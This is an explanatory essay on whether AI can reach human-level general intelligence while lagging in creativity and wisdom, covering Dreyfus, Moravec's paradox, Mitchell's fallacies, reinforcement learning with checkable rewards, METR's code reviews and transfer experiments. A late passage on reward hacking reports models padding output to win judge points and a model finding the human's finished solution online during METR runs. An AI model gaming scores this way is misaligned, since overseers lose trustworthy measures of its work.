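# Can AI reach human-level general intelligence if it lags in creativity and wisdom?

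## The objection and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means human-level general intelligence, the ability of one system to do nearly all the cognitive tasks that people can do, about as well as they do. Others define intelligence differently. The AI researcher François Chollet, for instance, defines it by how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about whether AGI is possible and how far off it is.

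Almost from the start of the dispute over AGI, critics have objected that AI has become very good at tasks with exact rules and right answers but has hardly advanced in broader mental abilities, such as inventing something worthwhile or judging well in a muddled situation. They conclude that AGI is out of reach, or at least that present research will not produce it.

A checkable task, such as doing a sum or writing code that must pass a set of tests, has a result that a program, a proof checker or an answer key can mark right or wrong. Objectors usually call these tasks "algorithmic". An open-ended task, such as writing a story or advising on a family quarrel, has many acceptable results and no agreed marking rule. Broad skills are abilities that people use across many kinds of situation, and the two in dispute are creativity and wisdom. Transfer is improvement on one kind of task that results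 from training on another.

### Four premises and two conclusions

As an argument, the objection has four premises:

1. AI has improved greatly on checkable tasks.
2. AI has improved little on broad skills.
3. Human-level general intelligence needs those skills.
4. Progress on checkable tasks does not lead to progress on broad skills.

People draw either a strong conclusion from these, that no machine can reach AGI, or a weak one, that current research methods will not reach it, or not soon. The psychologist Gary Marcus drew the weak conclusion in Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* (2022). He granted that machines "may someday be as smart as people", but said general-purpose, human-level AI was probably decades away.

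The strong conclusion does not follow from the four premises. Premises 1 and 2 describe what machines have done so far, and premise 4 describes what one sort of progress leads to. All three could be true if the field were merely working on the wrong thing. To conclude that "no machine can", the objector needs premise 3 and the further claim that nothing engineers build could ever have the broad skills. An objector who can defend that further claim does not need premises 1 and 4.

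The weak conclusion depends on premises 2, 3 and 4. If broad skills have improved a good deal, there is no lag to explain. If general intelligence does not require them, the lag does not prevent AI from reaching it. And if progress does transfer, the large gains in premise 1 are a reason to expect broad skills to improve too. Premise 1 mostly supplies the contrast, and few people on either side dispute it. The argument also assumes, without stating it, that current research makes progress only on checkable tasks. A company that trained its systems directly on stories or advice might improve them at both, even if premise 4 were true.

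Premise 3 is partly a matter of definition. Telling stories and giving advice are cognitive tasks that people do, so a system that is very bad at them falls short of AGI as defined here. But the standard is what people can do, and most people are neither great novelists nor sages. The premise is therefore safe if it refers to ordinary competence, but much less so if it refers to exceptional ability.

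### How current systems learn

A neural network is a mathematical function that uses a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that engineers train first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks.

Pretraining is the text-prediction stage. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every next token, which may be a fragment of a word). The training program then computes a penalty, commonly −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats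 the process over an enormous quantity of text. Nobody supplies rules of grammar or a list of capital cities, but the network learns such things to the extent that they help with prediction. Pretraining is hard to place in the objection's division of tasks, because every prediction has a right answer even when the text is a poem or a letter of condolence.

In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts and receives a score for each. The training program then adjusts the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For a program that plays the board game Go, the score can be whether it won. For a language model, the score may come from a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem, or from a second network that imitates people's ratings.

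Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare AI systems with each other or with people. Much of the evidence on all four premises comes from benchmarks, and their names can mislead. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, listed three well-known tests of the time with "question answering", "reading comprehension" and "general language understanding" in their titles. The best machines had outscored people, typically paid online workers, on all three, and headlines said that computers read better than humans. But the tests covered only narrow versions of those abilities, and many of them allowed shortcuts, meaning statistical regularities that lead to the right answer without the skill in question. Mitchell called such names "wishful mnemonics", a term from a 1976 critique by Drew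 McDermott for labels that take for granted what still has to be demonstrated. The same caution applies to any test with "creativity" or "wisdom" in its title.

### Chess, translation and the first-step fallacy

Creativity was among the goals for AI from early on. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and an optimist about the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.

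In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Hubert Dreyfus (1965) compared these forecasts with the record eight years later. Dreyfus, a philosopher writing for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found that one branch of the field after another had quick early success and then stalled. A checkers program had beaten a former Connecticut champion, but the chess program that Simon wrote with two colleagues lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Translation researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, but over the next ten years five government agencies spent about 16 million dollars without getting good translations. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who surveyed the translation work, explained that its early promise had fooled people because the many problems researchers solved quickly were the simplest ones.

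Dreyfus thought the stalls had a common cause, and he sorted intelligent activity into four classes to show where computers would get stuck.

| Class | Examples | Dreyfus's verdict for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic (meaning and context are irrelevant) | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Programmable |
| Simple formal (explicit rules, small enough to calculate) | Noughts and crosses, checkers, proofs in simple logic | Programmable |
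| Complex formal (explicit rules, too many possibilities to calculate) | Chess, Go | Programmable only to a small extent |
| Non-formal (meaning depends on context that nobody has spelled out) | Riddles, natural-language translation, recognition of distorted patterns | Not programmable |

Betting on horses was one of Dreyfus's non-formal cases. A program can get some way with the horse's age, its jockey and its past performance. But the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, or the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, and the list of facts that could matter is endless. A program would never finish examining them all, and if it left them out, it would sometimes miss the one that decided the race. He argued that people keep such possibilities at the edge of awareness without going through them one by one.

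Dreyfus complained that AI researchers placed all intelligent behaviour on one continuum, and therefore took success with simple formal problems as a promise of success with the rest. This is an early form of premise 4. Bar-Hillel called this error the "first-step fallacy". In a 2012 essay that Mitchell quotes, Dreyfus described it as the belief that the field has been "inching along a continuum" towards AI from the start, so even a trivial improvement to a program brings the goal nearer. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing.

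The monkey joke is a limited argument. It shows that a program's success at one task is not enough to conclude that more work of the same kind will lead to general intelligence, but it does not rule that out. To do so, an objector has to name an obstacle, as Dreyfus did with common sense.

Dreyfus's boundary has proved wrong in places. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. In 2021 Mitchell, herself a sceptic, listed Go and translation between hundreds of languages among the things that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines. Dreyfus had put translation in the class of tasks with no prospects, and had written that real advances there must await "computers of an entirely different sort". Digital computers now translate, but by learning from examples rather than following hand-written rules. Dreyfus had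 said that people learn non-formal skills from examples too. He was therefore right about the limits of hand-written rules but wrong about the limits of the hardware. His deeper argument, that human skill rests on know-how nobody can state in full, remains open.

### Moravec's paradox

The best-known summary of AI's uneven record comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec wrote that computers can fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it is difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed the difference to evolution, which has refined seeing and moving for something like a billion years, so people do them without effort and don't notice how complicated they are. In his view, abstract thought feels hard only because people are still bad at it, having done it for perhaps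 less than a hundred thousand years.

Objectors often cite Moravec's paradox, but it fits their case only loosely because it concerns skills that every toddler has. Creativity and wisdom, at least in their admired forms, are rare and difficult for people too. If what is difficult for people were easy for machines, creativity and wisdom should be among the easy things for AI to achieve. An objector can answer that wise judgement draws on a great deal of unnoticed social and practical knowledge. That may be so, but it is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

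In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan questioned whether the paradox is true, pointing out in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody had ever tested it. A test would take a sample of all tasks and plot their difficulty for people against their difficulty for machines. Many tasks are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers find neither kind interesting, so they talk about tasks like football, which is easy for people and hard for robots, and searching the web, which is hard for people and easy for machines. If only these tasks are counted, the results will necessarily fit the paradox. Narayanan also cites computer vision, once a standard example of a hard problem. Its performance improved sharply around 2012 and 2013, using ideas that researchers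 had largely worked out before Moravec published his book.

If Narayanan is right, nobody can predict which skills machines will acquire next from how much effort those skills take humans. That removes one support for premise 4 and one reason for optimism about abstract reasoning. He would still distinguish closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete, from open ones such as law, where they are not. This distinction is much closer to the objection than Moravec's contrast is.

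### Mitchell's restatement and the replies to it

Mitchell wrote her 2021 paper to explain why AI keeps going through "springs" of money and confidence and "winters" of disappointment. Her opening exhibit was the self-driving car, which several companies had promised for 2020. She blamed four fallacies:

- that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence (the first-step fallacy);
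- that what is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines (the belief that Moravec's paradox contradicts);
- that a program or a benchmark has the ability its name suggests;
- that intelligence is all in the brain, with no essential part for the body or the emotions.

The continuum fallacy matters most for the objection. Mitchell noted that commentators had hailed Deep Blue, then IBM's question-answering system Watson, then OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as a step towards general intelligence. She also observed that getting machines to use in one setting what they had learned in another was still an open problem in 2021, which corresponds to premise 4. Her remarks on the body and the emotions bear on premise 3. She described human intelligence as a tightly integrated system of emotions, desires, selfhood and common sense, and said it is unclear that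 anyone could separate out a purely rational part and build only that. She did not claim that AGI is impossible. She wrote that no one yet knows how to give machines common sense, and she thought research on how young children develop was an encouraging place to look.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2021), in a forum thread on *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, made two replies that have lasted. The first was that GPT-3, unlike a program that only plays chess, could often do a new task after a user typed in a few worked examples, with no further training. Ngo thought this ability, called few-shot learning, was so important that it was misguided to deny that GPT-3 was any step towards general intelligence. His second reply was that Moravec's paradox applies in both directions. If chess and Go turned out to be easy for AI, people should be open to the possibility that mathematics and physics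 are easy too.

One reply to the second point is that chess and Go are finite games on a small board, while mathematics and physics have no such bounds. Still, future results could confirm or refute Ngo's remark, and mathematics is the natural place to look for them. Even complete success there would leave part of the objection unanswered, since it would only show what AI can do where results can be checked.

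A longer critique on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* (2021), added that narrow successes do spread somewhat. Methods that worked for board games also worked on other problems where a program searches through a tree of possible moves. This helped the company DeepMind move quickly from its Go program AlphaGo to MuZero, a system that also learned to play Atari video games. The example is sound, but all of those games are scored, so it only shows transfer between tasks with checkable results, while premise 4 concerns transfer from those tasks to ones without checkable results.

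The reviewer also tried to quantify generality, putting chess at 0.001 per cent of general intelligence and GPT-3 at 1 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, GPT-3 is then closer to full general intelligence, two orders of magnitude away, than to chess, three orders away. The figures are guesses, and the reviewer admitted to using a "dumb heuristic". A more serious problem is that placing chess, GPT-3 and a human being on one scale assumes the continuum that Mitchell denies, so the calculation cannot count against her. The reviewer did agree with her that the first-step fallacy is real, and that researchers tend to think their latest advance is less narrow than it is.

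The two sides disagree about whether a system that handles many kinds of text has begun to acquire a general ability or has only acquired many narrow ones. Few-shot learning is evidence of a general ability, and it considerably weakens the comparison with chess programs. It does not settle how far such a system can get with creativity or wisdom.

### The AI effect

Defenders of AI often complain about objections of this kind that once a machine can do something, people stop calling it intelligence. This is called the AI effect, and the computer scientist Larry Tesler is credited with its shortest version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Chess is the usual example. It was considered a mark of high intellect until Deep Blue won, after which critics said that the machine had merely calculated by brute force. Reading printed text and recognising speech were also once core problems of AI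 and are now ordinary software. On this view, creativity and wisdom are just abilities that machines don't have yet, and people will stop calling them intelligence when machines acquire them.

The complaint has some historical truth, but it doesn't refute premise 2, which is about the abilities of machines. A critic who has changed the standard five times may still be right about what machines can do today.

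Moving the line can also be reasonable. People took chess as a sign of intelligence because a person who plays it well can generally plan and learn in other settings. Deep Blue could only play chess, which was evidence that chess is a poor indicator of general ability in machines. Creativity was already part of the debate in 1957, when Simon predicted that computers would compose music, so critics did not introduce it later as a fallback.

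The complaint does justify expecting objectors to name beforehand a result that would count as creative or wise if a machine produced it. If they dismiss every successful machine poem as mere recombination, whatever the poem is like, premise 2 can't be tested and isn't worth arguing about. Enthusiasts should also keep their definitions fixed. When self-driving cars failed to arrive in 2020, Mitchell noted, some people tried to redefine "full self-driving" so that existing cars would qualify.

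## Why AI improves fastest where answers can be checked

Engineers can cheaply and effectively improve a language model at tasks whose results a program can check. Their methods for other tasks are slower and less reliable. This difference explains much of why AI has improved more at some tasks than at others. It also makes premise 4 partly testable, because researchers can train a model only on checkable tasks and then see what else has improved.

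### How one training step works

Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe it as the main driver behind "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long working before they answer. A common version, group relative policy optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek. For a single mathematics problem, it works like this:

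1. The model writes several separate attempts, often 8 or 16. They differ because the software picks each next word at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns.
2. A checking program compares each final answer with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program works out how each attempt did compared with the rest of its group: advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
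4. The training program adjusts the model's parameters so that the words in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable, and the words in attempts with a negative advantage less probable. A larger advantage means a larger adjustment.

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each right attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. (Programs that divide by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation get +1.62 and −0.54.) If only one attempt is right, it gets +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to problems the model almost always or almost never solves.

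These steps don't show the model how to solve the problem. Every word in a successful attempt gets the same advantage, including wrong turns and lucky guesses. The method depends on sound reasoning reaching the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, over thousands of problems.

If all eight attempts get the same mark, every reward equals the mean, so the top of the fraction is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing zero by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. This does little harm when all eight attempts are right. But *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when all eight are wrong, the model gets no signal from the problems it most needs to learn from. This version of the method can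 only strengthen something the model already does at least occasionally.

A letter of condolence, unlike a mathematics problem, has no answer key, so step 2 needs a judge. If two judges have opposite tastes and the program averages their marks, the letters may all get the same score, which leaves no training signal, just as when every attempt fails. Using a single judge restores the signal, but the model then learns that judge's taste. The formula can also magnify trivial differences. If the judge gives four letters 7.0 out of 10 and the other four 7.1, perhaps only because the judge's mood changed, the mean is 7.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The advantages are then −1 and +1, so the tenth of a point changes the model as much as the difference between four wrong and four right solutions to a mathematics problem.

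### Tasks that are cheap to check

Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) argued that this has become one of the most important facts about AI. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but anyone can see whether the site works. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as long to check as to do. Some are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

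Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He listed five properties that help:

- everyone agrees what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution;
- the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

People can also make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand, such as writing an answer key or tests for a program. Wei predicted that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Advice on a family quarrel is hard to check because the relatives disagree about what a good outcome would be and may not see one for years.

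Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he also observed that almost all popular benchmarks from the past ten years have the first four properties, and that it would be hard for a benchmark without them to become popular. That leaves hardly any hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. Narayanan found the same selection problem in the evidence for Moravec's paradox. The training method is better evidence for Wei's law than the benchmarks, because it requires fast, reliable scoring.

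Wei observes that the tasks easiest to train on are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks, so a chart of benchmark scores mostly shows the abilities that improve fastest. Critics can fairly object that such charts overstate general progress. Wei, an AI enthusiast, likewise expected a "jagged edge of intelligence," with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks. But his argument is about how easy tasks are to train on, so it gives a reason to expect broad skills to lag, not to think they can't improve.

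### The same code, marked by tests and by people

Software is a good place to measure the overstatement, because code can pass all its tests and still be unusable. In *Research Update* (2025), METR, an American non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, graded the same code with automated tests and by hand. The researchers took 18 requested changes from two large open-source projects, whose own developers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each, and 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in early 2025, attempted the changes without seeing the tests that the developers had written for their own solutions. METR ran those tests on the model's code, then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand to judge whether the project could accept the code as it stood.

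About 38 per cent of attempts passed the tests, with a margin of error of 19 points either way. None of the 15 that METR reviewed was acceptable. Four of these had passed the tests, and METR found the following faults in them:

| Fault | Attempts with it (of the four that passed) |
|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 |
| Too few tests of its own | 4 |
| Poor or missing documentation | 3 |
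| Formatting problems | 3 |
| Other poor code quality | 2 |

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each of the four, about a third of the time the whole job originally took. Apart from errors in the core function, the faults were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed.

The sample was tiny, METR's own staff did the reviewing, and both projects have stricter standards than most software. METR (2026) addressed much of this in a follow-up. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems with automatic tests.

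Reviewers are inconsistent too, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68 per cent. Even after METR corrected for this strictness, the reviewers' approval rate for AI changes was about 24 percentage points below the changes' pass rate on the tests. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass.

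A gap of this kind supports the claim that measured progress overstates useful progress, but it does not show that the unmeasured qualities have stood still, as premise 2 requires. METR estimated that human acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but called this weak evidence. When it counted only models that led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Reviewers' complaints about Anthropic's models became milder, though only after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had drawn more complaints about core functions than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Fewer of Claude Opus 4's attempts failed the tests, and more had poor quality as their only fault. Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the quality. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote code of clearly lower quality than Anthropic's models did. METR did not claim that the remaining gap was a limit on ability.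 The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review.

A few weeks before METR published its follow-up, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems or their solutions had got into the models' training data, and advised people to switch to another one. Contamination is another reason to distrust high scores, but it probably doesn't explain METR's gap, since a memorised copy of the accepted solution should satisfy reviewers as well as tests.

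The same caution applies to METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* lists automatic scoring as one way the tasks behind this measure differ from real work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour at a 50 per cent success rate, which is consistent with its 38 per cent success rate on jobs that averaged 1.3 hours. By the stricter standard of producing code that a project could use at once, it succeeded on none of the jobs METR reviewed.

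### Does training on mathematics improve anything else?

Premise 4 concerns abilities less closely related to the trained task than tidy code is to working code. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available models that did well at mathematics and found that most of them had not carried their gains over to other fields. The training method best predicted whether the gains carried over. Models trained by reinforcement learning tended to improve in other fields. Models trained by imitation, which means learning to reproduce worked solutions word by word, often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

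These models differed in many other ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They took Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with only the final answers used to check its work. The table gives some of their scores, in per cent.

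| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (conversational questions) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
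| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (recognising made-up statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised every score here, so premise 4 is false if it means that training on checkable tasks never helps with anything else. The programming result is the most convincing, because reinforcement learning made the model considerably better at programming, while training it to imitate good mathematics made it worse.

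The gains in the last four rows are less impressive than they look. Huan and colleagues measured transfer by dividing the average relative gain on a group of tests by the average relative gain on mathematics. For these four tests, which need little reasoning, the result was 29 per cent. But nearly nine-tenths of the gain came from CoQA, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Without CoQA, the figure would be about 5 per cent. The low starting score on CoQA may also mean the model was not yet giving its answers in the expected form. Yue and colleagues noticed that models often give badly formatted or nonsensical answers before this kind of training, and a model that merely learns to answer properly will score higher on almost any test.

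A larger limitation is that Huan and colleagues scored everything by accuracy. Commonsense questions about time are very different from competition mathematics, but they still have right answers. The experiment therefore shows transfer from some checkable tasks to others, as DeepMind's move from Go to Atari games did. It didn't test story writing or advice, so it can't settle premise 4 for the tasks objectors care about most.

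Huan and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference between the two methods. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model using its own attempts, while imitation adjusts it to match text that another model wrote. They compared the models' internal activity and word probabilities before and after training, and both changed less under reinforcement learning than under imitation. On mathematics problems, the words whose ranking reinforcement learning changed most were largely logical ones such as "But" and "So", while imitation also changed many words unrelated to the task. The skill that spread to other subjects was perhaps mainly working through a question in steps, which would help with science and programming but less with tasks that are difficult for other reasons.

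### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers also dispute whether this training adds abilities at all, even in mathematics. Yue and colleagues tested this using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model with a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem will usually fail at the first attempt, but it has a 99.4 per cent chance (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning teaches a model something new, the trained model should solve problems that the original, or base, model cannot solve in hundreds of attempts.

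They found the opposite. On mathematics, programming and problems with images, the trained models did better when each had a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another experiment, training raised success at the first attempt on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

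A model that answers a problem 256 times will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's working on 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right. It had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The researchers concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model much more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ways of reasoning. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the written working of a stronger one, did let the small model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

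If training on checkable answers doesn't create new ability even in mathematics, an objector can say that it won't do so in broader areas either. But then the mathematical ability must have come from pretraining, which also uses novels and letters. Pretraining might have left comparable undeveloped ability in writing or advice, which a suitable reward could bring out. This would count against transfer from mathematics, but direct training on open-ended tasks could still work.

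Several groups disputed the conclusion in 2026. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argued that pass@256 would fall under standard training even if the model were learning new things. If a model has a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it narrows the range of solutions the model tries, which may put other problems out of reach. Most of standard training goes into problems of this kind. In one of their runs, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised first-attempt success on two other benchmarks from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent but cut pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

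Chen and colleagues then followed the problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of others. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, using a variant that penalises wrong attempts even when all eight are wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. So there are probably real gains that don't show in the overall figure, but they seem small. The group's most refined method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, a difference of three of the 30 problems. On three other benchmarks it gained 0.4 points or less. All of this work used models of about 7 billion parameters and one set of training problems.

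Cai and colleagues got a bigger effect by adding solutions from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model being trained could solve, trained it on the stronger model's solutions, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 across five models ended 9.8 points above the base models', whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. This doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, because the new ideas came from the stronger model. It suggests that a small number of such solutions is enough to get past the zero-signal problem.

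*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) questions the distinction between learning new skills and becoming more reliable at existing ones. It starts from the fact that the chances of getting each step right multiply. If a problem needs 40 correct steps, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will solve it about once in 7,500 attempts, and would probably fail 256 times in a row. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds about once in eight attempts. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that was out of its reach, which is a new ability for someone who wants to know what AI will be able to do.

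### Combining skills

Broad skills draw on many abilities at once, so it matters whether a model can combine what it has learned separately. Researchers have tested this on small artificial problems, with mixed results.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tested models on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 7 and 25 can make 100 as (7 − 3) × 25. After reinforcement learning, the models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and build expressions with unfamiliar structures, though they remained weak at some structures, particularly long unbalanced ones. *OMEGA* (2025) found much less generalisation. Its models learned individual mathematical skills well, often scoring above 69 per cent, but almost always failed on problems that required combining two of them. On problems that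 required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

One explanation is that models need some examples of combined skills before they can get better at combining them. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites an observation by Lifan Yuan and colleagues that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a more limited result. Reinforcement learning taught models to solve problems with three to five parts if they had first been trained by imitation on some two-part problems, but models that knew the same individual skills and had seen no combined examples did not improve at all. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69 per cent on three-part problems after training on two-part problems, compared with 40 per cent after training on single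 problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while practice on the separate skills prepares models less reliably for combined tasks.

These experiments point to a weaker version of premise 4, in which skills spread from the tasks a model trains on mostly to tasks with a similar structure, and much less to ones that need a new approach. All the experiments used problems with right answers, many of them invented for the purpose, and most used small models, so they are a poor basis for predicting how well a much larger model will write a novel or handle a moral dilemma.

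### Rewards for work without an answer key

Instead of waiting for skills to transfer, companies can try to train on open-ended tasks directly if they find a substitute for the answer key. The group formula works with any number as a reward. *OR Else* (2026), for example, applies it to scores from a reward model, a second network trained to predict people's preferences.

To build a reward model, engineers show people pairs of answers and record which one they prefer. They then train the model to give the preferred answer the higher score. The usual penalty is −log σ(*a* − *b*), where *a* is the score of the preferred answer, *b* is the score of the other, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference into a probability. The penalty is about 0.13 if the preferred answer scores two points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower. After training on enough pairs, the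 model can score answers that nobody has rated.

Another substitute is a model judge, a language model that grades each attempt. Engineers can make its grades more consistent by giving it a rubric, a list of specific criteria to apply one at a time. METR's list of five faults could serve as a rubric for code, with one point for each fault an attempt avoids.

A rubric can help with the zero-signal problem. All 15 attempts that METR reviewed were unacceptable, so a pass-or-fail grade would have given them the same mark. But 40 per cent had three of the five faults, another 40 per cent had four, and the rest had all five, so a score that counted faults would have separated them. If eight attempts at one task varied in the same way, the model could learn from the differences in score.

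Training rewards whatever raises the score, even if the judge scored the answer wrongly. If a judge gives a point for documentation without checking whether it is useful, a model can earn the point with pages of useless comments. Researchers call this reward hacking. Chen and colleagues cite work from 2016 onwards on how optimizing for a stand-in measure can make the real result worse.

Even a strict checker can reward a model for something other than solving the problem. Chen and colleagues found that a checker that looks for the final answer in a box partly rewards models for formatting answers correctly. When they counted a correct answer in any box, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. METR had to discard several of its 2025 runs because the model had found the human developer's finished solution online. A judge of condolence letters has no answer key, and a model could raise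 its score in many more ways without writing a better letter.

Human judgement is also an unreliable standard to copy. Experienced maintainers approved only 68 per cent of changes that their own projects had once accepted, and a judge that imitated them perfectly would be just as strict and inconsistent. Random disagreement of this sort slows learning but tends to cancel out over many examples. A consistent bias, such as a slight preference for longer answers, pushes every training step in the same direction. Training on human preferences also tends to make a model's answers less varied, which matters for creative work.

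In August 2025, METR described how well model judges can replace automatic checks on messier, more subjective tasks as an important question. If they do it well, METR reasoned, the gap between test results and human reviews is less likely to be a fundamental barrier. The objection depends on the same question. Premise 4 supports the weak conclusion only if training on open-ended tasks also fails, and that depends on whether a judge's scores still match real quality after thousands of training steps aimed at raising those scores.

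## Measuring general ability

Transfer experiments compare only a few tasks at a time, and a model that has improved at eight tasks may still be poor at a ninth. Researchers need a measure of general ability to judge how close AI is to AGI. Some test systems on unfamiliar puzzles. Others copy the range of tests that psychologists give people, or look for a common factor in models' existing scores.

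### Skill and intelligence

Chollet's 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines skill as how well a system does a particular task. It defines intelligence as how efficiently the system gains skill at new tasks, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. The definition also accounts for how different the new tasks are from the ones it practised.

Chollet separates skill from intelligence because engineers can produce the first without the second. They can write chess knowledge into a program, or have it play millions of games against itself, and it will play very well without being any quicker to learn a second game. Suppose two people reach the same standard at a card game, one after ten games and the other after a thousand. They are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent in Chollet's sense, unless she had spent years playing a very similar game.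 A fair test must therefore control for earlier knowledge and practice, which is hard with a model trained on much of the internet.

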